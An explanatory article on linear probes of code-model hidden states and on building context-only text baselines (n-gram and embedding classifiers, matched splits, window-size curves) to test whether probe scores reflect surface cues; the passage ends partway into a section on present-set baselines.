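# Context-only baselines for linear probes of code models

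## What a linear probe of a code model measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry information about a property of the input. A code model is a language model trained on source code, so the input is a program or a programming task, and the property might be the type of a variable or the presence of a bug. The activations also carry the text of the program, and sometimes a few words of that text are enough to give the answer. A probe can therefore score high even when the model doesn't represent the property, though researchers often take a high score as evidence that it does. A context-only baseline checks whether the text is enough by predicting the same label from all or part of it, without using the activations.

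### From program text to hidden states

Take this short Python program:

```python
def total_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total = total + p
    return total

bill = total_price([3, 4, 5])
```

Before a code model processes the program, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like `return` is usually one token, while a longer name may take several. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) gives the example of `getStatus`, which splits into `get` and `Status`. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers.

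Most current code models are transformers. In a transformer, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to what was already there, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

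This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a list of numbers called that token's hidden state at that layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) studied a model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per hidden state. In that model, a 50-token program produces 50 × 36 = 1,800 hidden states.

A researcher therefore has to choose a layer and a token. The chosen token is the readout position, and it matters a lot in models that process text from left to right, because attention in these models blocks all later tokens. A hidden state can only reflect the code prefix, the text up to and including its own token. At the first `total` in the snippet, the model has not yet received the loop, so no probe there can pick up what the loop does.

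In an assignment, the variable's name comes before the expression that determines its value, so Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, insert another mention of the variable after the statement and take the hidden state there. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, cut part of a function's name out of each program and take the hidden state at the marker where the model would begin to fill the gap. Di Cicco uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. Troshin and Chirkova average the hidden states over a whole name or a whole snippet. Some older code models, such as CodeBERT, attend in both directions, so their hidden states can also reflect the text that follows.

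### The probe itself

The usual formula comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image classifiers:

predicted probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, and b holds one extra number per label. Multiplying h by W and adding b gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Gorgone and Carcassi distinguish eight variable types, and one of their two models has hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so a probe for the type has 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 weights plus the eight numbers in b. The model has far more parameters, 1.1 billion.

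To train the probe, the researcher runs the model on many labelled programs, stores the hidden states, and adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, averaged over the examples. The model stays frozen, so training the probe does not change it. Alain and Bengio point out that this training problem is convex, so the probe cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. They compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

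The probe is linear because a more powerful classifier might work out the property by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so it cannot step through a loop. If it succeeds, the argument goes, any difficult computation the task required must have happened in the layers below.

Even a linear probe can overfit. Di Cicco has 444 programming tasks and 2,560 numbers per hidden state, and with more numbers than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any assignment of labels to its training set, including a random one. Only the score on held-out programs is therefore informative. Di Cicco compresses the hidden states, penalises large weights, and tests on the fifth of the tasks left out of training, repeating this over 50 random splits. Picking whichever layer does best on the test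 set would also inflate the score, so Di Cicco picks the layer using only the training tasks.

Near-duplicates are a further problem with code, because programmers copy files and one program yields many hidden states. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) splits its data by program, keeping all of a program's hidden states on the same side of the split. Vasson and colleagues also keep detected copies of the same source together.

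Researchers began probing code models some years after probing had become familiar in language research. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to work from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Over the next few years it spread to translation systems and sentence encoders. In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) described probing as almost absent for source code. They knew of one earlier example, which predicted only the programming language. They built four probing tasks for code, and Troshin and Chirkova built eight a year later.

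### The labels

Code is a convenient subject for probing because ordinary programming tools can produce the labels. In language research, somebody usually has to annotate the sentences by hand. The snippet above can supply four kinds of label:

| Property | Label in the snippet | How to obtain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node type in the syntax tree | The loop is a `For` node, `total + p` a `BinOp` (binary operation) | Parse the program |
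| Variable type | `bill` is an `int`, a whole number | Use a type checker, or generate programs with known types |
| Value during execution | `total` is 0, then 3, 7 and 12 | Run the program |
| Passes its tests | Yes, if the tests expect 12 for `[3, 4, 5]` and 0 for an empty list | Run the tests |

The abstract syntax tree in the first row is the parser's tree of the program. In the snippet's tree, the root has two children, the function definition and the assignment to `bill`, and the function's body consists of an assignment, a `For` node and a `Return` node. Karmakar and Robbes use 20 node types from Java methods as labels. Troshin and Chirkova use a token's place in the tree, written as a path from the root, so [1, 2, 1] means the root's first child, then that node's second child, then that node's first child. *What, Where, and How* (2026) has probes for 24 syntactic concepts that have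 their own keywords.

Gorgone and Carcassi probe for variable types. They generate matching Python and Java programs that use four basic types (strings, Booleans, integers and floating-point numbers) and lists of each. *From Brewing to Resolution* probes for execution values. The model gets a Python program followed by a question, and the probe predicts the program's answer from the hidden state at the final position.

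The label in the last row of the table depends on the whole program, and small edits can flip it. Indenting `return total` by four more spaces makes the function stop after the first item and return 3 instead of 12. Di Cicco's probe takes the model's hidden state at the end of the task description and predicts whether the program the model is about to write will pass. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) probes for properties of a program that an agent is still editing, such as whether it is well formed.

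### The scores

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It is hard to interpret without knowing how well a trivial rule would do. The simplest is the majority-class baseline, which always guesses the most common label, whatever the input. In Di Cicco's data, the model's first attempt fails on 266 of the 444 tasks, so always guessing "fail" is right 60% of the time, and a probe with 65% accuracy would be only five points better. In Karmakar and Robbes's data, the 20 node types are equally common, so always guessing the same one is right only 5% of the time.

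For yes-or-no labels, many studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, however rare the positives are.

Average precision also starts from the ranking. Moving a cut-off down the list, one records at each step the precision P (the share of examples above the cut-off that are positive) and the recall R (the share of all positives that lie above it). The formula in scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* is then

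AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

which is the average of the precisions, weighted by how much each step adds to the recall. Its chance level is the share of positives in the data. For the balanced pairs of Vasson and colleagues that is 0.50. In a collection where one function in twenty is vulnerable it would be 0.05.

The same probe can score quite differently under these measures. Suppose a probe ranks six programs from most to least likely to pass their tests, and the actual results, in that order, are pass, pass, fail, pass, fail, fail. The ranking puts the passing program first in eight of the nine pairs of one passing and one failing program, so the AUROC is 0.89. Precision at the ranks of the three passing programs is 1, 1 and 0.75, which gives an average precision of 0.92. Accuracy depends on the cut-off. It is 0.67 if the probe labels the top three programs as passing and 0.83 if it labels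 the top four as passing. So a score of 0.9 in one study and 0.8 in another may not reflect any difference between the probes.

Chance and the majority class are also very weak baselines, because neither uses any of the program's text. If a probe beats them, the hidden state contains some information that predicts the label, but the comparison doesn't identify what that information is.

### Two explanations of a high score

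Suppose a probe correctly predicts from the hidden state at the end of the snippet that `bill` is an `int`, and does equally well on thousands of other held-out programs.

One explanation is that the model has computed the type. Its layers would have connected the call to the function, used the facts that `total` starts as a whole number and that the loop adds whole numbers to it, and produced a hidden state in which the result's type is easy to identify.

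The other, simpler explanation is that the probe predicts the type from nearby context. The last few tokens before the readout position are `[3, 4, 5]`, and attention can copy information about them into the hidden state. In ordinary programs, whole numbers next to a variable called `bill` occur with the type `int`, and a linear probe can learn that association from its training examples. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) raised this possibility for English sentences in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*.

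On ordinary code both explanations predict a high score, because programmers choose names and write literals that fit the types. They predict different results if one changes `total + p` to `total + p / 2`. Division in Python produces a `float`, so `bill` is now 6.0, but the last line of the program is unchanged. A probe that depends on the last line will still predict `int`.

The plausibility of the second explanation depends on the label. It is most plausible for syntax, because the word `for` is nearly identical to the name of the node type, `For`. For execution values, its plausibility depends on the program. The final value of `total`, 12, appears nowhere in the snippet, but the final value of `p`, 5, appears in the list. For test results, the probe need not rely on a particular word. Di Cicco names prompt length as a superficial property that a probe might pick up.

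A linear probe measures how accessible a property is to a linear classifier in the model's hidden state. Everything in that state comes from the input and the model's fixed weights, and Alain and Bengio point out that layers never add information about the input; they only rearrange or lose it. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as raw numbers. The numbers contain at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to run away. Similarly, the text of the snippet already determines that `bill` is 12, since a Python interpreter needs nothing else to compute it. To credit the model with making the property accessible, one needs to know that it was clearly less accessible in the text itself.

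The two explanations of the same probe score therefore lead to different conclusions about what the model represents. Under the first, the model represents something about how the program behaves, while under the second it has a record of recent words, which any language model needs to predict the next one. Neither explanation shows that the model uses the property when it writes code. Belinkov's review treats that as a separate question, which a probe score cannot settle because the probe is trained separately from the model.

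A probe that depends on familiar names and phrasing may do well on held-out programs from the same source but fail on a company's codebase with different conventions, or on code that an attacker has written to look harmless. This matters for practical uses such as vulnerability detection, to which *LPASS* (2025) applies linear probes. It also matters for a probe like Di Cicco's, which might one day flag tasks that a model is likely to get wrong before the model attempts them. *False Sense of Security* (2025) raises the same concern about probes that screen prompts for malicious requests. If the words alone predict the label just as well, a small text classifier could do the job without running a large model.

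## How hidden states come to carry the surrounding text

A probe usually gets the hidden state of one token at a time. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), for example, trains a linear classifier to predict a token's node type in the syntax tree from that token's vector alone. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that such a vector already contains information about the other words when the probe receives it. They are disputing the argument that a classifier that never receives the neighbouring tokens can't work out the answer from them, so the model must have done so already. They quote a 2019 version from Lin and colleagues, who hold that such a probe cannot "compute complex contingencies among the representations of multiple words".

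### What attention copies

In a transformer, this information arrives through the attention step, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position t, a head computes a query vector qₜ. At each position i that it may attend to, it computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. All three are linear functions of the hidden states, after a rescaling step. The head's output is a weighted average of the values:

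output at t = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, with aₜᵢ proportional to exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √c)

Here c is the length of the query vector, and the weights aₜᵢ sum to 1. If nearly all the weight falls on the previous token, the head adds a linearly transformed copy of that token's hidden state to the vector at position t. *Sightline* (2026) notes that attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions. Hybrid models also have state-space layers that do this.

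Some attention heads in trained models copy the previous token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) averages attention weights over many inputs and identifies one head in a language model as the clearest "previous token head". Several other heads attend strongly to the previous token, and the weights responsible for the behaviour span more than one head.

The copies accumulate from layer to layer. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) writes out the residual stream for a simple case with two heads in sequence. After the first head, the vector at a position is the sum of its own token and position embeddings and a transformed copy of the embeddings from one other position. The second head attends to a position that already holds a copy from elsewhere, giving a sum of eight embeddings, four for tokens and four for positions. The heads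 that copied each embedding determine its subspace, so a later head can pick it out separately, and a linear probe could too.

### The neighbouring-word experiment

Kunz and Kuhlmann measured how much of the neighbouring text one can recover from a single token's vector. They ran English sentences through BERT, a transformer that attends in both directions, and ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks. For each offset, from three words before the token to three words after, they trained a separate classifier on 43,124 examples to predict the word at that position from the token's vector. The classifiers chose among 8,282 word types.

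| Word to recover | BERT, best layer | ELMo, before context | ELMo, first context layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word itself | 84.8% | 85.0% | 81.5% |
| Previous word | 51.2% (layer 2) | 11.3% | 43.9% |
| Next word | 62.3% (layer 3) | 12.1% | 43.7% |
| Two steps away | 24.2% (layer 6) | 7.6% | 21.5% |
| Three steps away | 14.7% | 5.6% | 12.8% |

BERT's layer 0 comes before any attention, so its vectors contain nothing about a word's neighbours in the particular sentence. The classifiers still identified between 6% and 12% of the neighbours correctly at this layer, presumably because some words tend to occur together, as "the" often follows "of". By layer 3, accuracy on the next word was at least five times as high. This fits an earlier finding by Clark and colleagues, who identified a head in layer 3 that attends specifically to the next token.

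These figures probably understate how much useful information about the context is available. A classifier that answers "walks" when the neighbour is "walked" is marked wrong, though for many tasks the two are nearly interchangeable. However, Kunz and Kuhlmann's classifiers had a hidden layer of 64 units, so a linear probe might not recover the neighbours as well.

### The context-only hypothesis

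From this result, Kunz and Kuhlmann formulated the context-only hypothesis, which is that a probe learns its task using only the identity of the neighbouring words. It is meant to work like a null hypothesis, so anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure in a model's representations should be able to reject it. They concluded that none of the controls then in common use was enough to reject it.

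A record with 62% accuracy for the next word, and far less for words further away, can still support a probe with 90% accuracy because the probe's labels are much coarser than words. Choosing among 20 types of syntax-tree node requires far less information than choosing among 8,282 words. For example, a probe doesn't need to distinguish "cat" from "dog" to detect whether the next token is an opening bracket.

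The hypothesis also offers another explanation for a pattern found in earlier studies, in which BERT's lower layers do best on local tasks, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, and its middle layers do best on sentence structure. Tenney and colleagues compared this to a traditional language-processing pipeline, which handles words first and sentences later. Kunz and Kuhlmann's results follow the same order. The immediate neighbours, which matter most for labelling nouns and verbs, are easiest to recover in layers 2 and 3, and words two steps away, which matter more for sentence structure, in layer 6. The pattern could therefore arise even if no layer represented grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann also suggest that BERT may beat ELMo on syntax probes because it keeps a more exact record of the neighbours.

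They did not test either suggestion, and we would also expect the correlation if the model used the neighbours to compute grammar in those layers. Still, a curve showing that syntax peaks in early layers and meaning in late ones is weak evidence of a pipeline unless the researcher also knows in which layers the relevant words are easiest to recover.

### How a linear probe can act as a text classifier

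Let eₖ be the embedding of the token at offset k, a list of m numbers, and let h be a hidden state of d numbers. Suppose that

h = Σₖ Aₖeₖ + r

Each Aₖ is a d × m matrix describing how the model transforms the embedding at offset k on its way into h. The remainder r contains everything else, including what the feed-forward steps compute. Attention weights vary with the input, so treating Aₖ as fixed is reasonable only for heads that attend to the same offset in most examples. Deviations from the fixed Aₖ also go into r.

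Now take a text classifier that never receives h. It gives each neighbour a score that is linear in its embedding, and adds up the scores:

s = Σₖ vₖ · eₖ + b

If there are N neighbours, one can stack their embeddings into a single list e of N × m numbers, stack the weights vₖ into v in the same way, and put the matrices side by side to form A. The two equations become h = Ae + r and s = v · e + b. Suppose A has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Then AᵀA has an inverse, and one can give the probe the weights

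w = A(AᵀA)⁻¹v

These weights satisfy Aᵀw = v, so the probe's score is

w · h + b = (Aᵀw) · e + b + w · r = s + w · r

The probe reproduces the text classifier's score with an error of w · r. When that error is small compared with the gaps between scores, the two give the same predictions. With several labels, the same construction works for each label's row of weights. It also works for every choice of v, so the best linear classifier on those neighbours has a corresponding probe. The researcher doesn't need to know A to find that probe, because training searches for any weights that predict the labels well, including these.

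Restricting the probe to be linear offers little protection here, because a linear probe can add up cues from neighbouring words.

Full column rank requires N × m to be no larger than d. In many models the embeddings are as long as the hidden states, so m = d and one complete embedding takes up all d dimensions. A linear probe then cannot exactly recover every linear rule on two complete embeddings. But a head copies only a value vector, which is usually much shorter. If each value vector had 128 numbers, a hidden state of 2,560 numbers could hold 20 of them without overlap. Here eₖ stands for the 128-number summary, and the text classifier can use only the distinctions that the summary preserves. Recovering one particular rule v does not require full column rank, only some w for which Aᵀw = v.

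Approximate recovery may still work when the vector is too small for exact recovery. Only one of the thousands of possible tokens is present at any offset, so most features are absent at any one time. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that with such sparse features, the number that a linear probe can read can grow exponentially with the vector's dimension. This mainly requires the direction representing each feature to be nearly orthogonal to the directions that probes use for the others, and any remaining overlap adds to the probe's error. The dimension also has to grow roughly with the square of the number of features present at once, so doubling the number of neighbours takes about four times as many dimensions.

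The assumption that h is mostly a sum is closely related to one that Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They describe a hidden state as a sum with one term for each word and its role, so "the actor will see the chef" contributes terms for actor as subject, see as verb and chef as object. For the hidden state at the full stop, this sum accounted for more than 60% of the variance in each of three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They then calculated probe weights directly from the fitted sum, using a step that isolates one role and is exact when the vectors for the roles are linearly independent. The calculated probes largely matched the accuracy of trained ones at naming the subject, verb and object.

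So in these models a linear probe can recover particular words from a vector at the end of the sentence, and the sum explains how. However, all the sentences followed one template, and a substantial share of the variance remained unexplained. That share could well be larger for real programs, which are much less regular.

### An integer after `range(`

Consider a probe that predicts whether a variable is an integer, applied to the second `n` in this program:

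```python
n = int(input())
for i in range(n):
    print(i)
```

Python's built-in `range` function takes integers and raises an error if given a string or a `float`. So when a variable comes directly after `range(` in working code, those two tokens are nearly enough to show that it is an integer.

Assume that the tokenizer splits `range(` into `range` and `(`. Let x₁ be 1 if the previous token is `(` and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the token before that is `range`. A text classifier can then predict "integer" whenever x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is positive, which happens only if both tokens are present. For the model, take a toy hidden state of three numbers:

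h = x₁(1, 1, 0) + x₂(0, 1, 1) + r

The two vectors are not multiples of each other, so the matrix has full column rank, and the formula for w gives (1/3, 2/3, 1/3). With r set to zero, the probe's scores are:

| Text before the variable | x₁, x₂ | h | w · h − 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `range(` | 1, 1 | (1, 2, 1) | 0.5 |
| `print(` | 1, 0 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.5 |
| `total =` | 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | −1.5 |

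These are exactly the text classifier's scores. The remainder would have to shift the score by more than 0.5 to change the prediction in the first two rows. The rule misses integers that appear after `print(`, but a real probe could also use other cues, such as the name `n`, which programmers often use for a count.

This calculation doesn't connect `n` to the line that assigns it. Changing the first line to `n = input()`, a common beginner's mistake, alters the type of `n` but leaves the cue in place, as the earlier edit to `total + p` did. The program then crashes at `range(n)`, so test data made up of working programs would contain few or no such cases, and the probe's accuracy would barely drop.

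The equation also distinguishes the two explanations of a high probe score more precisely. On the context-only hypothesis, the probe's accuracy comes from the sum Σₖ Aₖeₖ. If the model has computed the type by tracing the assignment, the result depends on how several tokens combine. A fixed linear copy of each token would generally not produce that result, so it would be part of r. Because the probe's score is a weighted sum of h as a whole, the researcher can't tell from accuracy alone which part the useful information came from.

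### What carries over to left-to-right models

Most current code models process text from left to right, so half of Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiment has no direct equivalent for them. The hidden state at the variable can still carry the `range(` cue, which comes before it, but the hidden state at `n` in `def repeat(n: int)` can't depend on the `int` that follows. A probe there may still predict the next token well, but only because the model learned to predict it in training.

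The cues don't have to be within three tokens. Many studies of code correctness use the hidden state of the last token, and *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) notes that this state has attended to the entire preceding text. Accuracy fell quickly with distance in BERT, but the attention formula doesn't require this, and a head can put most of its weight on a token hundreds of positions back. Some models use sliding-window layers, which set the weights outside a fixed window to zero, but information can still travel further by passing through several layers.

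Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, ran the closest equivalent of the neighbouring-word experiment on left-to-right models. Unlike the earlier study, theirs used linear probes, applied to every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe predicted a token at a position between three before and one after the readout position. On ordinary text, the Llama-2-7b probes became gradually less accurate through the layers for the current and previous tokens, but more accurate for the next token.

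The decline was much sharper at the last token of a word or name that the tokenizer had split into pieces. There, the current and previous tokens became hard to recover within the first few layers. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that the model combines the pieces into a representation of the whole word. Code is full of names like `getStatus`, so the same could happen at `Status`. A probe might then recover `get` poorly as a separate token but still easily recover the complete name, which is often the more useful cue. This extrapolates from general-purpose Llama models, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a model trained mainly on code.

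*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in left-to-right transformers, different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states. In principle, then, the hidden state at the last token identifies the entire prompt. When a linear probe's accuracy falls with depth, the text has therefore become harder for the probe to read but is still in the vector.

Several newer studies measure this for the token at the readout position. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), linear probes recover an English word's base form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers. Accuracy falls with depth, although large left-to-right models keep more of this information than BERT does. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a less steady pattern in models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma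 3. The token's identity is easy to read at first, hardest to read around the middle of the network, and then partly readable again before a final drop near the output.

A probe on a middle layer may still pick up textual cues, because a coarse feature of a word can remain readable after its exact identity has become hard to recover. Li and Subramani also probed for inflection, such as whether a word is plural or in the past tense, and in English the accuracy stayed close to 90% or higher throughout the network. In code, a probe might fail to recover which number came before the readout position but still detect that it was a number, which is enough to predict many type labels.

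These studies give little indication of how much of a vector reflects other tokens. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, give a rough idea for six left-to-right models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They took words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, and divided the variation in the words' hidden states by source. The word itself accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation, its grammatical class for at most 3%, and its specific context for 56% to 72%. The context share would include both information copied from neighbouring tokens and anything the model had computed from them, so it is only an upper limit on the copying.

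## How to build and score a baseline that sees only the text

A context-only baseline is usually an ordinary text classifier, which takes little time to train. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, Chiu (2026) trained a text classifier on 21,854 C and C++ functions in about 23 seconds on a laptop. Making the comparison fair is harder. Almost any probe will beat a baseline that is too weak, and a baseline given text that the model hadn't processed may match the probe thanks to that extra text.

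### Choosing the text

The integer probe from the previous section gets the hidden state at the second `n` in a program that begins with `n = int(input())` and `for i in range(n):`. Its baseline could get any of several inputs.

| Input | Content in this example | Possible cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target name | `n` | Programmers often use `n` for a count |
| Local window of two tokens | `range` and `(` | `range` takes integers |
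| Code prefix | Everything up to and including the second `n` | The call to `int` in the first line |
| Prompt length | One number | Long programs may contain a different mix of types |

The local window tests the context-only hypothesis most directly, because the hypothesis is about neighbouring words. The prefix is the most complete input and prompt length is the crudest. But Di Cicco uses prompt length alone as the baseline for code correctness, where it reaches an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe.

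Comparing the probe with the best of several text inputs is safer than comparing it with only one, because a probe that beats one input may still depend on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) does this for probes that detect harmful requests, using four inputs from the prompt, which are single words, single words plus pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters. The character sequences did best, so they became the baseline.

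Windows and prefixes often contain the target name, so a good score could come from the name or its surroundings. To find out which, one can replace the name with a placeholder, as Vasson and colleagues do in one of their code baselines.

The baseline's input should include comments if the model received them. Chiu keeps comments and warns that they may contain words like "bug", "fix" or "security", which reveal the label without any analysis of the code. Relying on these words is a flaw in a vulnerability detector, but a probe can benefit from them too, so a baseline without them would be too easy to beat. A researcher who doesn't want comments to affect the result should remove them from both the baseline's input and the model's prompt.

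### Stopping where the model stopped

For a left-to-right model, the baseline's text has to end at the readout position. Suppose the probe reads the hidden state at `n` in `def repeat(n: int)`. A window with two tokens on each side would include `int`, and the baseline would score close to 100% using a word the model had not yet processed. The researcher might then wrongly dismiss a good probe. If the window instead leaves out text the model did process, the probe gets credit for copying that text.

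Vasson and colleagues had to build two sets of baselines. The first covers their full corpus of 3.5 million variables and uses windows of 100 bytes of code on either side of up to eight occurrences of each variable. Some of that code comes after the probe's readout token, so they do not compare these scores with their probes' scores. They write that a fair comparison needs the same variables, negative examples, splits and accessible context. The second set meets these conditions, and its code prefix stops at the readout token.

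Fill-in-the-middle prompts complicate this rule because they change the order of the code. Many code models can fill a gap in a file, and to do that well they need the code on both sides. The usual prompt has a marker and the code before the gap, then a second marker and the code after the gap, then a third marker, after which the model writes the missing part. A left-to-right model has therefore already processed the end of the file when it reaches the third marker. Gorgone and Carcassi take their hidden states at that marker, so a matching baseline would need the code from both sides of the gap.

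In a fill-in-the-middle prompt that puts the code before the gap first, the hidden state of a token near the start of the file can't reflect the code after the gap, because that code comes later in the prompt. Some models put the code after the gap first, so the hidden state can reflect it. The researcher should therefore build the baseline's text by cutting the prompt, rather than the original file, at the readout position. This text should include any instructions, worked examples or inserted tokens before that position. If the model's input was truncated at a maximum length, the baseline needs the same truncation.

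### Turning the text into numbers

The usual features are n-grams, sequences of n adjacent words, code tokens or characters. The classifier gets a list with one number for each n-gram in its vocabulary. A raw count would give a lot of weight to n-grams that occur nearly everywhere, such as `=`, so most studies use TF-IDF, which stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

weight of t in d = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t))

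Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the n-gram t occurs in the text d, N is the number of training texts, and df(t) is the number of training texts that contain t. Suppose `=` occurs in 800 of 1,000 training windows and `range` occurs in 50. A window with two `=` signs and one `range` gets 2 × ln(1.25) = 0.45 for `=` and 1 × ln(20) = 3.00 for `range`. Software packages add smoothing and rescaling, which change the numbers slightly.

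A logistic regression then learns one weight per n-gram and turns the weighted sum into a probability. For two labels, it has the same form as the probe and differs only in the numbers it takes as input.

The default settings of common tools suit English better than code. Scikit-learn's TF-IDF function converts text to lower case and ignores punctuation and single-character words. On the `range(n)` program, it would discard `(`, `=`, `n` and `i`. Chiu replaces the defaults with a tokenizer that keeps operators, punctuation, numbers and capital letters, and takes single tokens and adjacent pairs as features. Vasson and colleagues use character sequences, two to five characters long for names and three to five for code prefixes. These can capture part of a name, like the `is_` in `is_ready`, which suggests a Boolean. Vasson and colleagues keep at most 12,000 features for names and 30,000 for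 prefixes, drop any that occur in only one training text, and replace a count of c with 1 + ln c so that repetition matters less.

N-gram counts ignore position, which is a weakness when the prefix is long. If `range(` occurs somewhere in 400 tokens of code, the counts don't show whether it comes directly before the variable. A baseline on the full prefix may therefore do worse than one on the last two tokens, even though the prefix contains those tokens. One remedy is to record each token's position, so that "`range` two tokens back" is a separate feature.

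Another baseline uses pretrained token embeddings. The researcher looks up a vector for each token in the window, joins the vectors end to end and trains a logistic regression on the result. This is the text classifier from the derivation in the previous section, with one set of weights for each position. It can also generalise to new names. If `num_items` never appeared in the training data, an n-gram classifier can use only fragments of the name, but the name's embedding may be close to that of `count`.

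The probe and the baseline should be trained on the same number of labels, especially when labels are scarce, because a text baseline can improve considerably with more of them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports, in a check on its lexical baseline, that a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text reached an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,082. Even with equal labels, the probe has an advantage from the model's pretraining, which has already brought similar words close together. If the gap between the probe and the baseline narrows as labels are added, that would point to this advantage rather than to a property the model computes.

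The baseline should be able to use every simple cue in the text but not to compute the property. A large enough neural network could learn to trace assignments and work out the type of `n`. If it matched the probe, this would only confirm that the text determines the type. Where to set the limit is a matter of judgement, and the choice is easier to defend if both classifiers are linear.

### Using the same test

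The probe and the baseline need the same training and test examples, the same scoring metric, and comparable tuning. Vasson and colleagues use validation data to choose the strength of the penalty on large weights for both, trying five values for the probe and three for the baseline.

Choosing the probe's best layer on the test data can inflate its margin over the baseline. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probes for whether a model will answer a factual question correctly, and compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines. Taking the best of 29 noisy scores inflates the result more than taking the best of four. Kazei warns that the margin would therefore be slightly positive on average even if the hidden states added nothing, and that margins within a couple of points of zero shouldn't be trusted. Choosing the layer without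 the test data, as Di Cicco and Tsatsos do, removes this bias.

Duplicated code is a more serious problem. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, a classifier can get the test copy right by memorising the training copy. An n-gram classifier with 30,000 features is good at this, and so is a probe with thousands of numbers per example. So duplication can inflate both scores, and it is hard to predict which it will inflate more.

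Removing only exact copies misses near-copies, since programmers often change a name or a comment in copied code. Vasson and colleagues link files that match exactly, files or functions that match after normalisation, and clones they had detected earlier. This gives 122,458 groups from 126,926 files, and each group stays on one side of the split. They do not keep whole projects together, so a project's variable-naming habits can still appear on both sides.

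Chiu's results suggest that a text baseline can do much worse on a project it wasn't trained on. The classifier that combined token counts with simple measures like function length reached an average precision of 0.642 when a random split mixed functions from the two projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. After training on FFmpeg alone, it reached only 0.436 on QEMU. Chance, the share of positives, was 0.456 in the first test and 0.426 in the second, so its lead over chance fell from 0.186 to 0.010. Some of that drop could be due to the smaller training set, which had 9,769 functions instead of 21,854.

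Chiu also replaced every identifier in the random split's test data with the same placeholder, and the score fell from 0.642 to 0.549. The classifier may have relied on names, but something else in the procedure may have caused part of the drop. A version that used only the simple measures, such as line count and brace depth, fell almost as far, from 0.638 to 0.550, although renaming should barely affect those measures.

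A split by project doesn't necessarily favour the probe. When Tsatsos tested the probes and the text baseline on prompts from a new source, the probes' lead shrank from 0.15–0.20 AUROC to 0.03–0.20. For a probe of code, it would be best to report both kinds of split.

### Plotting the score against the window size

Because any single window size is arbitrary, one can train the baseline on windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and so on up to the whole prefix, using the same examples each time. One can then plot the baseline's score against window size, with the probe's score as a horizontal line.

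If the curve reaches the line at two tokens, the immediate neighbours are enough to match the probe. If it gets there only at 200 tokens, the cues are further away, perhaps in an import statement or the function's first line. If it levels off well below the line, the probe has access to something that this kind of classifier cannot get from the text, however much it receives.

The curve may also rise and then fall. A larger window contains everything in the smaller one, so a perfect classifier would never do worse with it. A falling curve means that the classifier has too many features for its training data. The researcher should retune the penalty at each size and use validation data to pick the window size whose score the probe must beat.

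### When the answer is one of a few candidates in the prompt

Some probes predict one of many possible answers, only a few of which appear in the prompt. The present-set baseline is the accuracy of guessing at random among the K answers that do appear, which is 1/K.

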